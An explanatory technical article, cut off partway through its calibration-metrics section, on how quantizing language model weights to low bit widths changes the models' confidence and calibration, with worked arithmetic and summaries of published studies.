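# Calibration and confidence shifts in quantized language models

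## Quantization and how a model's confidence is read

Quantization means storing a model's numbers in fewer bits. A large language model has billions of numbers called weights, or parameters. Developers have usually released each weight at 16 bits, and quantization commonly cuts this to 8 or 4. The smaller model fits on cheaper hardware, often runs faster, and in many cases answers test questions almost as well as the 16-bit original, called the full-precision model. But quantization can still change the model's confidence, which here means a number between 0 and 1 that the model attaches to an answer. People and software use this number to decide whether to accept, check or discard the answer. Researchers have measured the effect of quantization on confidence mostly in open models with about 1 to 70 billion parameters, released between 2022 and 2025 and quantized after training.

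### Rounding weights to 4 bits

Four bits can encode 16 different values, the integers from 0 to 15. To map weights onto these integers, the common uniform scheme, which *Does Compression Preserve Uncertainty?* (2026) describes in its benchmark of compressed models, uses a scale, a zero point and rounding to the nearest integer. The scale s is the distance between two neighbouring values that the format can represent. The zero point z is the integer that stands for a weight of zero. For a weight w, the stored integer q and the recovered weight ŵ are

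q = round(w / s) + z

ŵ = s × (q − z)

with q cut off at 0 and 15. Take the five weights −0.62, −0.11, 0.03, 0.27 and 0.88. They span 1.50, and 15 steps have to cover that span, so s = 0.10. Zero lies 6.2 steps above the smallest weight, so z = 6.

| Weight | Weight ÷ scale | Stored integer | Recovered weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.62 | −6.2 | 0 | −0.60 | +0.02 |
| −0.11 | −1.1 | 5 | −0.10 | +0.01 |
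| 0.03 | 0.3 | 6 | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| 0.27 | 2.7 | 9 | 0.30 | +0.03 |
| 0.88 | 8.8 | 15 | 0.90 | +0.02 |

A layer multiplies its weights by activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes from the input text, and adds up the products. If the five activations are 1, 2, −1, 1 and 0.5, the sum is −0.16 with the original weights and −0.05 with the recovered ones, an error of 0.11. Many such errors cancel over thousands of weights, but the remainder passes through the later layers and affects the scores from which the model picks its answer.

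One extreme weight makes the rounding much coarser for the other weights that share its scale. If 0.88 were replaced with 2.38, the span would double and the scale would become 0.20. The weight −0.11 would then be rounded to −0.20, nearly twice its size. Quantization software therefore usually gives each small block of weights its own scale. Two recent formats, MXFP4 and NVFP4, do this with 4-bit floating-point numbers, whose values are unevenly spaced from −6 to 6. As *Four Over Six* (2025) explains, MXFP4 stores one 8-bit scale for every 32 values, which adds a quarter of a bit per weight, and NVFP4 stores one for every 16, which adds half a bit.

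"4-bit" is thus a nominal figure. According to the *PsyLite Technical Report* (2025), the popular Q4_K_M format of llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, stores most blocks of weights at 4 bits and some key ones at 6. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (2026) compares 13 llama.cpp formats, including Q4_K_M, on a single model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The formats range from 3 to 8 nominal bits. The model takes up about 15 GiB at 16 bits per weight and would take up a little under 4 GiB at exactly 4 bits.

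### Methods, and what they round

Round-to-nearest (RTN) applies the arithmetic above to each weight separately. GPTQ rounds a layer's weights in order, adjusting the remaining ones to offset the errors made so far, so that the layer's output on sample text changes as little as possible. AWQ uses sample text to find the weights that are multiplied by the largest activations, and rescales them so that rounding changes them less. The bitsandbytes library rounds weights in blocks as the model loads, without sample text, and its 8-bit method, LLM.int8(), handles the few dimensions with extreme activations at higher precision.

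Papers and model cards (the descriptions that developers publish with a model) use "calibration data" to mean the sample text that guides rounding during quantization, which is unrelated to calibrated confidence. For example, a user's card on FriendliAI for a 4-bit version of Google's Gemma 4, *Gemma 4 12B it AWQ INT4 Multimodal LongContext*, lists 128 "calibration samples" of up to 4,096 tokens, including document questions, coding prompts and transcripts. Listing them doesn't show whether the model's confidence can be trusted, so "quantization samples" is a safer name. *Does Compression Preserve Uncertainty?* uses "calibration set" in another sense, for the answered questions that set the cut-off for prediction sets, which are sets of candidate answers built to contain the right one at a chosen rate.

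Quantization can apply to the weights alone or to the activations too. W4A16 means 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations. For example, in *Kimi-K2-Instruct-quantized.w4a16* (2025), Red Hat stored the weights as 4-bit integers, left the activations unchanged, and reported a memory saving of about 75%. W4A4 also reduces the activations to 4 bits, which is harder because activations change with every input and contain extreme values. Methods such as QuaRot first apply a mathematical rotation to spread out those extreme values.

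Accuracy can differ widely between W4A16 and W4A4. On the six-option questions in *Does Compression Preserve Uncertainty?*, where guessing would score about 17%, Llama-2-7B averaged 47.1% at full precision, 46.2% under GPTQ in W4A16 and 22.0% under QuaRot in W4A4. The 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 fell only from 72.5% to 66.5% under QuaRot. A statement about "4-bit models" therefore means little without the setting and the model's size. Hardware is one reason to attempt W4A4 anyway. *Four Over Six* notes that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the only ones that supported NVFP4 when it appeared, need both matrices in a multiplication to be in that format.

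### From scores to probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before each token, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantized Can Still Be Calibrated*, print a school science question that will serve as an example. It asks which element has one more proton per atom than chlorine, and offers sulfur, argon, fluorine and bromine. The right answer is argon, and the Llama model they tested chose bromine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the logits were these:

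| Option | Logit | e to the power of the logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sulfur | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.17 |
| Argon | 1.5 | 4.48 | 0.29 |
| Fluorine | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| Bromine | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.47 |

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to all four would leave them unchanged. Bromine's logit is 0.5 higher than argon's, which makes bromine e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as probable. If quantization lowers bromine's logit by 0.2 and raises argon's by 0.2, the model still picks bromine, but bromine's probability falls from 0.47 to 0.40. A test that counted only right answers would miss this change.

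This calculation leaves out most of the vocabulary. *Does Compression Preserve Uncertainty?* likewise takes the softmax over only the six option letters, two of which stand for "I don't know" and "None of the above". The result is each option's probability given that the model answers with one of the letters. If the letters together held only 60% of the probability over the whole vocabulary, an option at 0.47 would have had a 0.28 chance of being the next token.

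### Ways of reading confidence

The simplest measure of confidence is the probability of the chosen option, but it needs a fixed list of options. For a free-text answer, one can multiply the probabilities of all its tokens. If the model writes "bromine (Br)" as three tokens with probabilities 0.50, 0.90 and 0.95, the whole string has a probability of 0.43. Long answers score low simply because they are long, and an answer that can be worded in several ways has its probability split among the wordings. Taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.75 in this example, removes most of the penalty for length.

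Another way to measure confidence is to ask the model about its answer. Zhong and colleagues show the model the question and its answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and divide the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". If "yes" has a probability of 0.30 and "no" has 0.50, confidence is 0.38. A model can therefore give bromine a higher probability than any other option and still give "no" a higher probability than "yes" when asked whether bromine is correct.

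Researchers can also ask the model to state its confidence in words or as a number. In Zhong and colleagues' version, the model first produces several alternative answers, then states its confidence in its original answer with the alternatives in view. This method doesn't require access to the logits, so it can be used with models available only through a company's interface. But the stated confidence is generated text, and the procedure doesn't tie it to the model's internal probabilities.

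Measuring agreement among repeated samples needs no logits either. The user asks the same question ten times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and counts how often the same answer returns. If the model replies with a single letter and samples straight from its probabilities, the count only estimates the softmax probability, and ten draws give a rough estimate. Agreement can add information when the model reasons in writing first or answers freely. With free-form answers, someone has to decide which differently worded answers agree. One method leaves that decision to a second language model, but Zhong and colleagues object that it fails on questions with several valid answers.

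| Reading, for the answer "bromine" | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Probability of the chosen option | 0.47 |
| Probability of the whole string | 0.43 |
| The same, averaged per token | 0.75 |
| Probability of "yes" when asked if the answer is right | 0.38 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.75 |
| Agreement among ten samples (six the same) | 0.60 |

Zhong and colleagues recorded the stated confidence of 0.75 from the full-precision model; the other values are invented. A program that showed only answers with a confidence of at least 0.5 would show this wrong answer under three of the six readings.

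Quantization can affect different readings of a model's confidence differently, and its effect on a single reading can vary by question. On the chlorine question, both 4-bit versions of the model (one made with bitsandbytes, one with GPTQ) stated a confidence of 0.5 where the original had stated 0.75, which was an improvement because the answer was wrong. On a question about how beavers build their homes, which the model got right, the original and the bitsandbytes version both stated 0.75, while the GPTQ version stated 0.25. Two hand-picked questions cannot establish a tendency, but they show why a reported change in confidence means little unless we know which reading and which quantization method were used.

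Accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers a confidence of 0.8, 80% of them are correct. Abstention means giving no answer. The model may write "I don't know", or software may withhold an answer whose confidence is too low.

### Low-precision releases in 2025 and 2026

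Quantized copies are now a common way to obtain open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of 2.2 billion downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, found a fivefold rise in quantization. In May 2026 the site's chief executive, Clément Delangue, counted 176,000 public models in GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp. Users had added about 5,100 a month from October to February and about 9,200 a month in March and April (Delangue, 2026). GGUF files can also hold 8-bit or 16-bit weights, so the 176,000 models are not necessarily all 4-bit.

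Download figures give a rough idea of use. The *Hugging Face Hub · Release Report* (2026) lists 1.14 million downloads in 30 days for the original coding model Ornith-1.0-35B and 1.79 million for the developer's own quantized GGUF copy. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning From the Best* that automated systems account for some download traffic. In their sample of 66,909 Hugging Face models, quantized models showed contrasting patterns of popularity in downloads and likes.

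Developers now publish 4-bit versions of their models themselves. NVIDIA's overview of the Mistral 3 family lists both Q4_K_M and 16-bit files for the smaller models. For Mistral Small 4, Mistral AI recommends the 8-bit version for best accuracy and warns that the NVFP4 version performs worse on long texts.

Other developers build the low precision into the model. According to NVIDIA's *Fine-tune and deploy gpt-oss MXFP4* (2025), OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 with its weights already in MXFP4. A Hugging Face listing shows 7.93 million downloads for the smaller of its two versions. The Chinese company Moonshot AI used quantization-aware training, in which a model is trained with rounded weights so that it adapts to them. According to the *Kimi K2 Thinking* model card, the company applied it in the last phase of training to the model's "experts", sub-networks of which only a few run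 for each token. The card for its 2.8-trillion-parameter successor, *Kimi K3*, lists MXFP4 weights and 8-bit activations, with quantization-aware training from supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) onward. NVIDIA's catalogue lists DeepSeek-V4-Pro with its experts at 4 bits and its other weights at 8. *Quartet* (Castro, Panferov and colleagues, 2025) trains models directly in a 4-bit format.

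A model trained with quantization may have no full-precision original to compare it with. When users on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page asked for a 16-bit Kimi K3, other users replied that the 4-bit version is the model. Software can unpack the 4-bit weights of Kimi K2 Thinking into a 16-bit format, but this does not restore the lost digits. A weight of 0.27 that was rounded to 0.30 stays at 0.30. Moonshot AI calls the speed-up from 4-bit weights "lossless", but all the benchmark results on the model card are at 4 bits, with no 16-bit results to check the claim against. Researchers can still test whether the confidence of these models matches their accuracy. To learn how much of any mismatch comes from quantization, they would need a second model trained the same way but without the rounding. An earlier 16-bit checkpoint is a poor substitute because it has also had less training.

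## Why uncertain answers shift most

Quantization changes a model's confidence most on answers the model was already unsure of. Researchers have found this pattern in the probabilities that open models assign to their answers, and have also found that the answers that change tend to be the uncertain ones. The softmax function explains much of this, because the same small change in the logits moves a probability of 0.50 about 25 times as far as a probability of 0.99. Quantization might also change the logits themselves more when the model is unsure, but there is little evidence of this so far.

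### From a logit change to a probability change

Take a question with two options. The margin m is the first option's logit minus the second's, and softmax gives the first option the probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

The slope of this curve, which is the rate at which p rises with m, equals p(1 − p). If quantization changes the margin by a small amount d, the probability therefore changes by about

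Δp ≈ p(1 − p) × d

The factor p(1 − p) peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.50 and shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1. When p is 0.99, the factor is only 0.0099. The table shows how p changes when the margin moves by 0.4 in either direction.

| Original probability | Original margin | After +0.4 | After −0.4 | Change predicted by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.599 | 0.401 | 0.100 |
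| 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.777 | 0.610 | 0.084 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.931 | 0.858 | 0.036 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.993 | 0.985 | 0.004 |

The formula is an approximation because the slope changes as the probability changes. At 0.90, the probability rises by 0.031 or falls by 0.042. Shifts that go up and down equally often would therefore lower the average from 0.900 to 0.894.

With more than two options, an option's probability p changes by about p times the difference between the change in its own logit and the probability-weighted average change in all the logits. In the chlorine example, bromine had a probability of 0.47 and its logit fell by 0.2, while argon had 0.29 and its logit rose by 0.2. The weighted average change is 0.29 × 0.2 − 0.47 × 0.2, or −0.036. Bromine's probability should then change by about 0.47 × (−0.2 + 0.036), or −0.077, which is close to the actual drop from 0.47 to 0.40. When one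 option holds nearly all the probability, the weighted average almost equals the change in that option's logit, so its probability barely changes.

The margin also determines whether the answer changes, because the model picks the other option only if quantization pushes the margin past zero. Any shift toward the other option is enough at a probability of 0.50, while at 0.99 the margin has to shift by more than 4.6.

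Uncertain answers would thus shift most even if quantization disturbed the logits equally on every question. Quantization would have an extra effect on uncertain answers only if d itself were larger on those questions. If probabilities near 0.50 moved by 0.100 on average and those near 0.99 by 0.004, both shifts would correspond to a margin change of about 0.4, so there would be no extra effect. If the probabilities near 0.99 moved by only 0.002, the margin change there would be about 0.2, half as large as on the uncertain questions. To detect an extra effect, researchers have to convert probability changes back into margin changes or record the logits directly.

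### The first measurements by level of confidence

In *When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?*, Proskurina, Brun and colleagues (2024) presented their work as the first attempt to explain the losses from quantization through a model's probabilities. They used GPTQ to round the weights of 13 models to 4 bits, with 128 passages of web text as the quantization sample. The models, all old by now, were five sizes of BLOOM (0.56 to 7.1 billion parameters), six sizes of OPT (0.125 to 13 billion), Mistral-7B and the original LLaMA-7B.

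The models answered six sets of multiple-choice questions without seeing worked examples. ARC Easy and OpenBookQA cover school science, BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions about a passage, and PIQA covers everyday physical knowledge. In HellaSwag and XStory, the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a text. For each option, Proskurina and colleagues multiplied the probabilities of all its tokens. Their published values imply that they then rescaled the products to add up to 1 across the options.

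This reading produces very high confidence on HellaSwag, where the options are long. If one ending's average log-probability per token is 0.2 higher than another's, their totals differ by 4.0 over 20 tokens. If those were the only two endings, the more likely one would have a probability of 0.98. The 7-billion-parameter models' average confidence in their chosen endings was about 96%, but they were right only 46% to 61% of the time.

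Proskurina and colleagues grouped answers by the full-precision model's confidence and averaged the absolute change in confidence within each group. For BLOOM-7.1B and OPT-6.7B on HellaSwag, they used five groups, from 0.25–0.40 up to 0.85–1.00. Confidence changed much more for answers with low original confidence than for those in the top group. They repeated the comparison on all six benchmarks, and the change was again smallest where the full-precision model had been most confident.

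Equal margin changes would produce a pattern like this. In the middle of the 0.40–0.55 group, p(1 − p) is 0.25. In the middle of the top group it is 0.07, and at 0.98, where many HellaSwag answers must lie if the average is 96%, it is 0.02. The groups confirm that the probabilities of uncertain answers shift most, but they don't show that the margins of those answers change more, because the published bars give changes in probability, not in the margin.

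Proskurina and colleagues also tested whether quantization changes larger models less. For every question, they took the probability of the true answer before and after quantization, then compared the two lists using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their average and is zero when they are identical. Averaged over the benchmarks, the divergence was smaller for larger BLOOM and OPT models. But LLaMA-7B moved further from its original than other models of similar size. A list of true-answer probabilities from separate questions is not a probability distribution, so these divergences are more useful for comparing models than as absolute amounts.

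The trend with size may partly reflect how many uncertain answers each model gives. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads probability over the options. On ARC Easy, average entropy falls from 0.84 for the smallest OPT model to 0.67 for the largest, so the largest has fewer answers in the range where a small logit change matters. On HellaSwag, however, entropy barely differs between the two (0.129 and 0.123), so larger models may have another advantage as well.

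### Did confidence fall where accuracy held?

Proskurina and colleagues reported both the model's confidence in its chosen answer and the probability it gave the true answer, whether or not it chose that answer. On HellaSwag, confidence in the true answer fell significantly in all four models of about 7 billion parameters, by 0.6 to 3.1 percentage points. Confidence in the chosen answer stayed near 96% and changed significantly only in LLaMA-7B, where it fell from 96.80% to 96.48%. Quantization therefore seems to lower confidence in right answers even where accuracy holds.

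A comparison with accuracy weakens that reading. The comparison below, which Proskurina and colleagues did not make, sets the HellaSwag accuracies from one of their tables beside the true-answer confidences from another.

| Model | Accuracy before | Change in accuracy | True-answer confidence before | Change in true-answer confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-7.1B | 46.49% | −1.11 | 46.24% | −1.01 |
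| OPT-6.7B | 50.51% | −0.65 | 50.37% | −0.59 |
| Mistral-7B | 61.30% | −1.53 | 61.14% | −1.41 |
| LLaMA-7B | 56.94% | −3.23 | 56.83% | −3.14 |

Before quantization, true-answer confidence is within 0.3 points of accuracy in every model. After quantization, it falls 91% to 97% as much as accuracy does. The two measures are close because these models put almost all the probability on one ending. BLOOM-7.1B gives the true answer a probability of about 97% when it is right and about 2% when it is wrong. The questions it gets right contribute 45.1 of its 46.24 points of true-answer confidence, so averaging the true-answer probabilities is nearly the same as counting right answers. On HellaSwag, the fall in true-answer confidence therefore mostly reflects lost accuracy. Confidence on individual questions could still rise or fall without showing in the averages.

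BoolQ is a better test because the models' average confidence in their chosen answers was only 64% to 76%, so true-answer confidence can change without a matching change in accuracy. In Proskurina and colleagues' appendix, true-answer confidence fell significantly for two models whose accuracy held. It fell by 0.39 points for BLOOM-3B while accuracy rose by 0.09, and by 0.34 points for BLOOM-7.1B while accuracy rose by 0.19. LLaMA-7B lost 2.51 points of accuracy and 5.35 points of true-answer confidence, more than twice as much.

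In these data, it is uncommon for confidence in the true answer to fall significantly while accuracy barely changes. Across 13 models and five benchmarks, accuracy moved by less than 0.2 points in nine combinations, and only the two involving BLOOM show a significant fall in true-answer confidence. This count excludes XStory because its published figures are inconsistent. Mistral-7B's accuracy of 79% and average confidence of 95% on these two-option questions imply a true-answer confidence of about 76%, but the table gives 47%.

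### Which answers change

Users can see a shift in confidence when the model picks a different answer. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) tested chat versions of Llama-2 and Yi, with 6 to 70 billion parameters, under several quantization methods. On seven benchmarks, accuracy usually stayed within two points of the original model's, but up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

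To explain this, Dutta and colleagues looked at the gap between the probabilities of a model's top two answers. The next table gives their results on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, for models quantized to 4 bits with bitsandbytes.

| Model | Average gap when right | Average gap when wrong | Right answers that changed | Wrong answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.715 | 0.493 | 12.8% | 19.9% |
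| Llama-2-13B | 0.720 | 0.435 | 8.7% | 16.9% |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.758 | 0.434 | 5.0% | 13.2% |
| Yi-6B | 0.720 | 0.363 | 10.3% | 23.9% |
| Yi-34B | 0.824 | 0.469 | 6.0% | 19.4% |

Wrong answers had narrower gaps and changed more often. For Llama-2-70B, Dutta and colleagues also found that answers with small gaps were the most likely to change.

These differences can keep accuracy stable. Suppose Llama-2-70B answers 60% of questions correctly. It would lose the right answer on 3.0% of all questions and change a wrong answer on another 5.3%. If 40% of those changed wrong answers landed on the right option, the model would gain the right answer on 2.1% of all questions. Accuracy would fall by only 0.9 points, although 5.1% of questions had changed between right and wrong. Dutta and colleagues note that changed wrong answers land on the right option more often than the one in three expected by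 chance, because the remaining options aren't equally likely.

Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) measured the link to uncertainty on a larger scale in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*. They took ten instruction-tuned models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2, Qwen 2.5 and Ministral families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and made five quantized versions of each. Four versions had 4-bit weights and one had 8-bit weights, all with 16-bit activations. The ten original models and their 50 quantized versions answered questions from 13 social bias datasets, nine of which offer fixed options.

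Hua and colleagues calculated the probability of each option as the geometric mean of its token probabilities. They measured uncertainty as entropy on a scale from 0, when one option has all the probability, to 1, when all options are equally likely. Answers with high uncertainty were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones. The table lists the share of answers that changed in five of the datasets.

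| Dataset | Entropy above 0.66 | Entropy 0.33 to 0.66 | Entropy up to 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 21% | 12% | 6% |
| BiasLens-Choices | 18% | 6% | 0% |
| CEB-Recognition | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| StereoSet | 11% | 2% | 1% |
| Jigsaw | 10% | 2% | 0% |

The drop should be steep if an answer changes only when its margin crosses zero. With two options, an entropy of 0.66 corresponds to a probability of about 0.83 and a margin of 1.6, while an entropy of 0.33 corresponds to a probability of about 0.94 and a margin of 2.75. A shift of 1.0 could therefore overturn some answers in the high-entropy group but none in the low-entropy group.

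On BBQ, which asks about people from different social groups, answers of medium uncertainty also change often because many of them are nearly tied between two options. Each question has three options, one of which is a version of "can't be determined". Hua and colleagues point out that the models gave this option almost no probability, so entropy clustered around 0.63, the value for an exact tie between two of three options. The margin between the top two options would predict changes on BBQ better than entropy does.

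Hua and colleagues found that the median and quartiles of uncertainty were similar before and after quantization, although some answers became more certain and others less. A model can therefore look stable on average even though its confidence in many individual answers has changed.

The number of bits also mattered. Changes in entropy varied two to three times as much under 4-bit round-to-nearest as under the 8-bit version. An 8-bit format divides the same range into 255 steps instead of 15, so each step, and the typical rounding error, is 17 times smaller. Hua and colleagues also report 4 to 6 times as many "behavioral changes" in 4-bit models. These are statistically significant changes in a dataset's overall bias score, not changes in individual answers, and they averaged 2% for the 8-bit method and 9% to 13% for the 4-bit ones. Larger models were not consistently more stable by this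 measure, but in the MMLU results of Dutta and colleagues, the larger Llama-2 models changed fewer answers.

### An experiment that altered uncertainty

A correlation between uncertainty and changed answers doesn't show that uncertainty causes the changes. Hard or oddly worded questions might make a model both uncertain and sensitive to rounding. Hua and colleagues therefore changed a model's uncertainty before quantizing it.

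Hua and colleagues used Qwen 2.5 0.5B and 5,322 BBQ questions about six social groups. They chose these groups because answers about them had changed unusually often or unusually rarely. They used half of the questions for training and half for testing. They tuned one version of the model with SimPO, a form of preference tuning that makes a preferred answer more probable than a rejected one. The preferred answer was "can't be determined" and the rejected one was the stereotype. This lowered the model's uncertainty. They trained another version to spread its probability more evenly between the two answers, which raised its uncertainty. They then rounded the weights to 4 bits.

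Answers changed more often after quantization when training had raised the model's uncertainty, and larger increases in uncertainty came with more changed answers. Hua and colleagues offer this as evidence of a causal link, but they caution that the training may have altered other properties of the model and that the link has not been fully established.

The model was tested on the same questions after each kind of training, so the wording of the questions is less likely to explain the whole result. But the result doesn't show that uncertainty makes the logits more sensitive to rounding. If training narrows the margin between two options, a shift of the same size changes more answers. Separating the two explanations would require comparing how much the margins change under quantization in the differently trained versions. The experiment also covers only one small model, one dataset and one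 quantization method.

### Testing for larger logit changes

Felicio (2026) provides the most informative test for an extra effect in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*. The study compared 802 altered copies of 19 open models, which have 1 to 72 billion parameters, with their originals. Many copies were quantized, and others had weights or whole layers removed or random noise added. At each position in a text, the original and the copy received the same preceding words, so earlier differences in wording could not build up.

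Felicio recorded how often the most probable token changed and how much probability moved between tokens. The second quantity, total variation, is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. The ratio of the first quantity to the second had a median of 1.05 and was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies.

This ratio gives an indirect check on margin changes. The most probable token changes mainly where the top two are nearly tied. Total variation also includes positions with wider margins, where the p(1 − p) factor scales down the effect of each margin change. If quantization changed margins more at near-ties than at other positions, the most probable token would change at more positions for the same total variation, and the ratio would rise.

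Felicio calculated the ratio that random noise would produce if it had the same strength at every position, regardless of the model's confidence. The overall size of the noise was chosen to match each altered copy. The predicted ratios differed from the measured ones by 4.2% on average, and by 3.0% on a set of programming answers kept aside for testing. On the main texts, the predictions were too high by a median of 3.2%. If margins had changed more at near-ties, the predictions would have been too low.

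A simpler calculation, based on the top two tokens, gives a similar result. It includes a correction factor that accounts for the remaining error and any link between the margin and the size of its change. With no link and no error, the factor would be 1. Across combinations of model and text, its median was 0.95, and the middle 80% of values lay between 0.89 and 1.07. Where the original margin was below 1, it narrowed 50.4% of the time at the median, about as often as it widened. Dutta and colleagues had already noticed that the log-probabilities of quantized models looked like the original values plus symmetric noise, though they offered this only as an analogy.

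These results suggest that the softmax arithmetic explains most of why shifts are concentrated on uncertain answers, at least among answers of low and moderate confidence. They are weaker evidence about very confident answers, because at a probability of 0.99 the p(1 − p) factor is so small that even doubling the margin change would barely affect total variation. The measurements also cover individual tokens in running text, not whole answers to multiple-choice questions. A direct test would group answers by their original margin and compare the average size of the margin change in each group.

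The concentration also depends on the text. In solutions to school mathematics problems, most tokens are nearly certain, and Felicio found that a few tokens account for most of the difference between the two models. In ordinary Wikipedia text, both the uncertainty and the difference are spread across more tokens. This applies only while the logit changes remain fairly small. When Felicio rounded weights to 2 bits, the most probable token changed in 94% to 100% of cases, so confident choices changed too.

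### Why the logit changes stay small

Each layer of a quantized model adds new errors and passes on those it received, so it isn't obvious that the logit changes at 4 bits should be small. *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (Chen, Beyer and colleagues, 2026) examined this in Qwen3-32B, which has 64 layers. Quantizing the model's weights to NVFP4, using round-to-nearest and no sample data to guide the quantization, lowered accuracy on six benchmarks by only 0.43 points on average.

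As a model processes a token, it carries a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, from layer to layer. Each layer reads the hidden state and adds an update to it. The error at any layer is the difference between the hidden states of the quantized and full-precision models. If e is the error a layer inherits and u is the error in its own update, the squared length of the combined error is

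|e + u|² = |e|² + |u|² + 2(e · u)

The last term is negative when the new error points partly against the inherited one. Suppose the inherited error e has length 3 and the new error u has length 2. If they are perpendicular, e · u is 0 and the combined error has length √13, or about 3.6. If e · u is −3, the combined error has length √7, or about 2.6, which is shorter than the inherited error.

In Qwen3-32B, the new errors tended to oppose the inherited ones. Over the first 48 layers, this cancelled about half of the growth that the new errors would otherwise have caused in the total error's squared length. Chen and colleagues compared the model with a version with random, untrained weights. Rounding distorted the weights of both versions by nearly the same proportion, but the untrained model showed almost no cancellation, and its final error was 5.5 times as large. The trained model therefore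 limits how rounding errors grow, so their small size cannot be the whole explanation.

Chen and colleagues tested whether cancellation was responsible by altering the errors in layers 17 to 48 while the model ran. The final error relative to the hidden state became 2.94 times as large when they removed each new error's opposition to the inherited one but kept its length, and 8.41 times as large when they reversed the opposing errors. This is stronger causal evidence than the preference-tuning experiment because the intervention acts directly on the proposed mechanism.

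Chen and colleagues investigated the source of the cancellation by separating the effect of rounding a layer's own weights from the layer's response to an input that already contained errors. The response accounted for 99.9% of the cancellation, so it doesn't come from lucky rounding. A trained layer thus partly corrects disturbances in its input, whatever their origin. The same tendency appeared in OLMo and Gemma models, under GPTQ and AWQ, and when the activations were also quantized. Researchers don't yet know why training produces it.

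The output layer further reduces the effect of the remaining error. By the end of Qwen3-32B, the error mainly rotates the hidden state, by about 12.5 degrees on average, and changes its length only slightly. Each token has a weight vector in the output layer, and the token's logit depends on the angle between that vector and the hidden state. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a rotation in an arbitrary direction hardly changes the angle to any particular weight vector. These angles changed by only 0.16 degrees on average.

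Chen and colleagues also found that the logits of top-ranked tokens change less in relative terms than those of lower-ranked tokens. Confident answers do not necessarily have smaller margin changes, though, because probabilities depend on the absolute changes in logits. In Chen and colleagues' theory, a logit's relative change grows with the tangent of the angle between the hidden state and the token's weight vector. Multiplying by the logit gives the absolute change, which grows with the sine if the weight vectors have equal norms. For angles of 70 and 85 degrees, the tangents are 2.7 and 11.4, but the sines are 0.94 and 1.00, so the absolute changes would be nearly the same for both tokens. This agrees with the success of plain random noise in Felicio's calculation.

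Even these limited changes can reverse close decisions between tokens. In the three kinds of text that Chen and colleagues tested, the most probable token changed at 8.3% to 12.7% of positions. At about 0.28% of positions, the length of the hidden state changed greatly and cancellation failed to contain the error. Chen and colleagues excluded these positions from their averages and found that some of them led to faulty output. High confidence offers little protection at these positions. For example, a margin change of −5 would lower a probability from 0.99 to 0.40.

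## What calibration error measures and which way quantization can push it

Quantization can change a model's confidence without making its calibration worse. If a model assigns a confidence of 0.90 to answers that are right 80% of the time, a fall to 0.85 brings confidence closer to accuracy, but if 90% of those answers were right, the same fall would introduce a calibration error. Several formulas measure how closely confidence matches accuracy, and which of two models scores better can depend on the formula used.

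Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

No finite test can check calibration directly, because few answers share exactly the same confidence. Metrics therefore either group answers with similar confidence or score each answer separately.

### Four metrics on eight answers

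In this example with invented numbers, a model answers eight yes-or-no questions. For each question, it chooses the answer to which it assigns the higher probability, and that probability is its confidence.

| Question | Probability of "yes" | Correct answer | Confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | yes | 0.95 | right |
| 2 | 0.90 | yes | 0.90 | right |
| 3 | 0.85 | no | 0.85 | wrong |
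| 4 | 0.70 | yes | 0.70 | right |
| 5 | 0.60 | no | 0.60 | wrong |
| 6 | 0.40 | no | 0.60 | right |
| 7 | 0.30 | no | 0.70 | right |
| 8 | 0.10 | no | 0.90 | right |

Expected calibration error (ECE) divides the range from 0 to 1 into M bins of equal width. If bin m holds n_m of the n answers, with accuracy acc_m and average confidence conf_m, then

ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |acc_m − conf_m|

With M = 4 bins, four answers fall between 0.50 and 0.75. Their average confidence is 0.65, and 75% are right. The other four have an average confidence of 0.90, and 75% are also right. ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.15, or 0.125. The model is underconfident in the lower bin and overconfident in the upper one, but ECE discards the sign of each gap. Maximum calibration error takes only the largest gap, which is 0.15.

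Adaptive calibration error (ACE), which Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, covers every option, including those the model doesn't choose. For each of K options, it sorts the questions by the probability of that option and cuts them into R ranges with equal numbers of questions:

ACE = (1 / KR) × Σ_k Σ_r |acc(r, k) − conf(r, k)|

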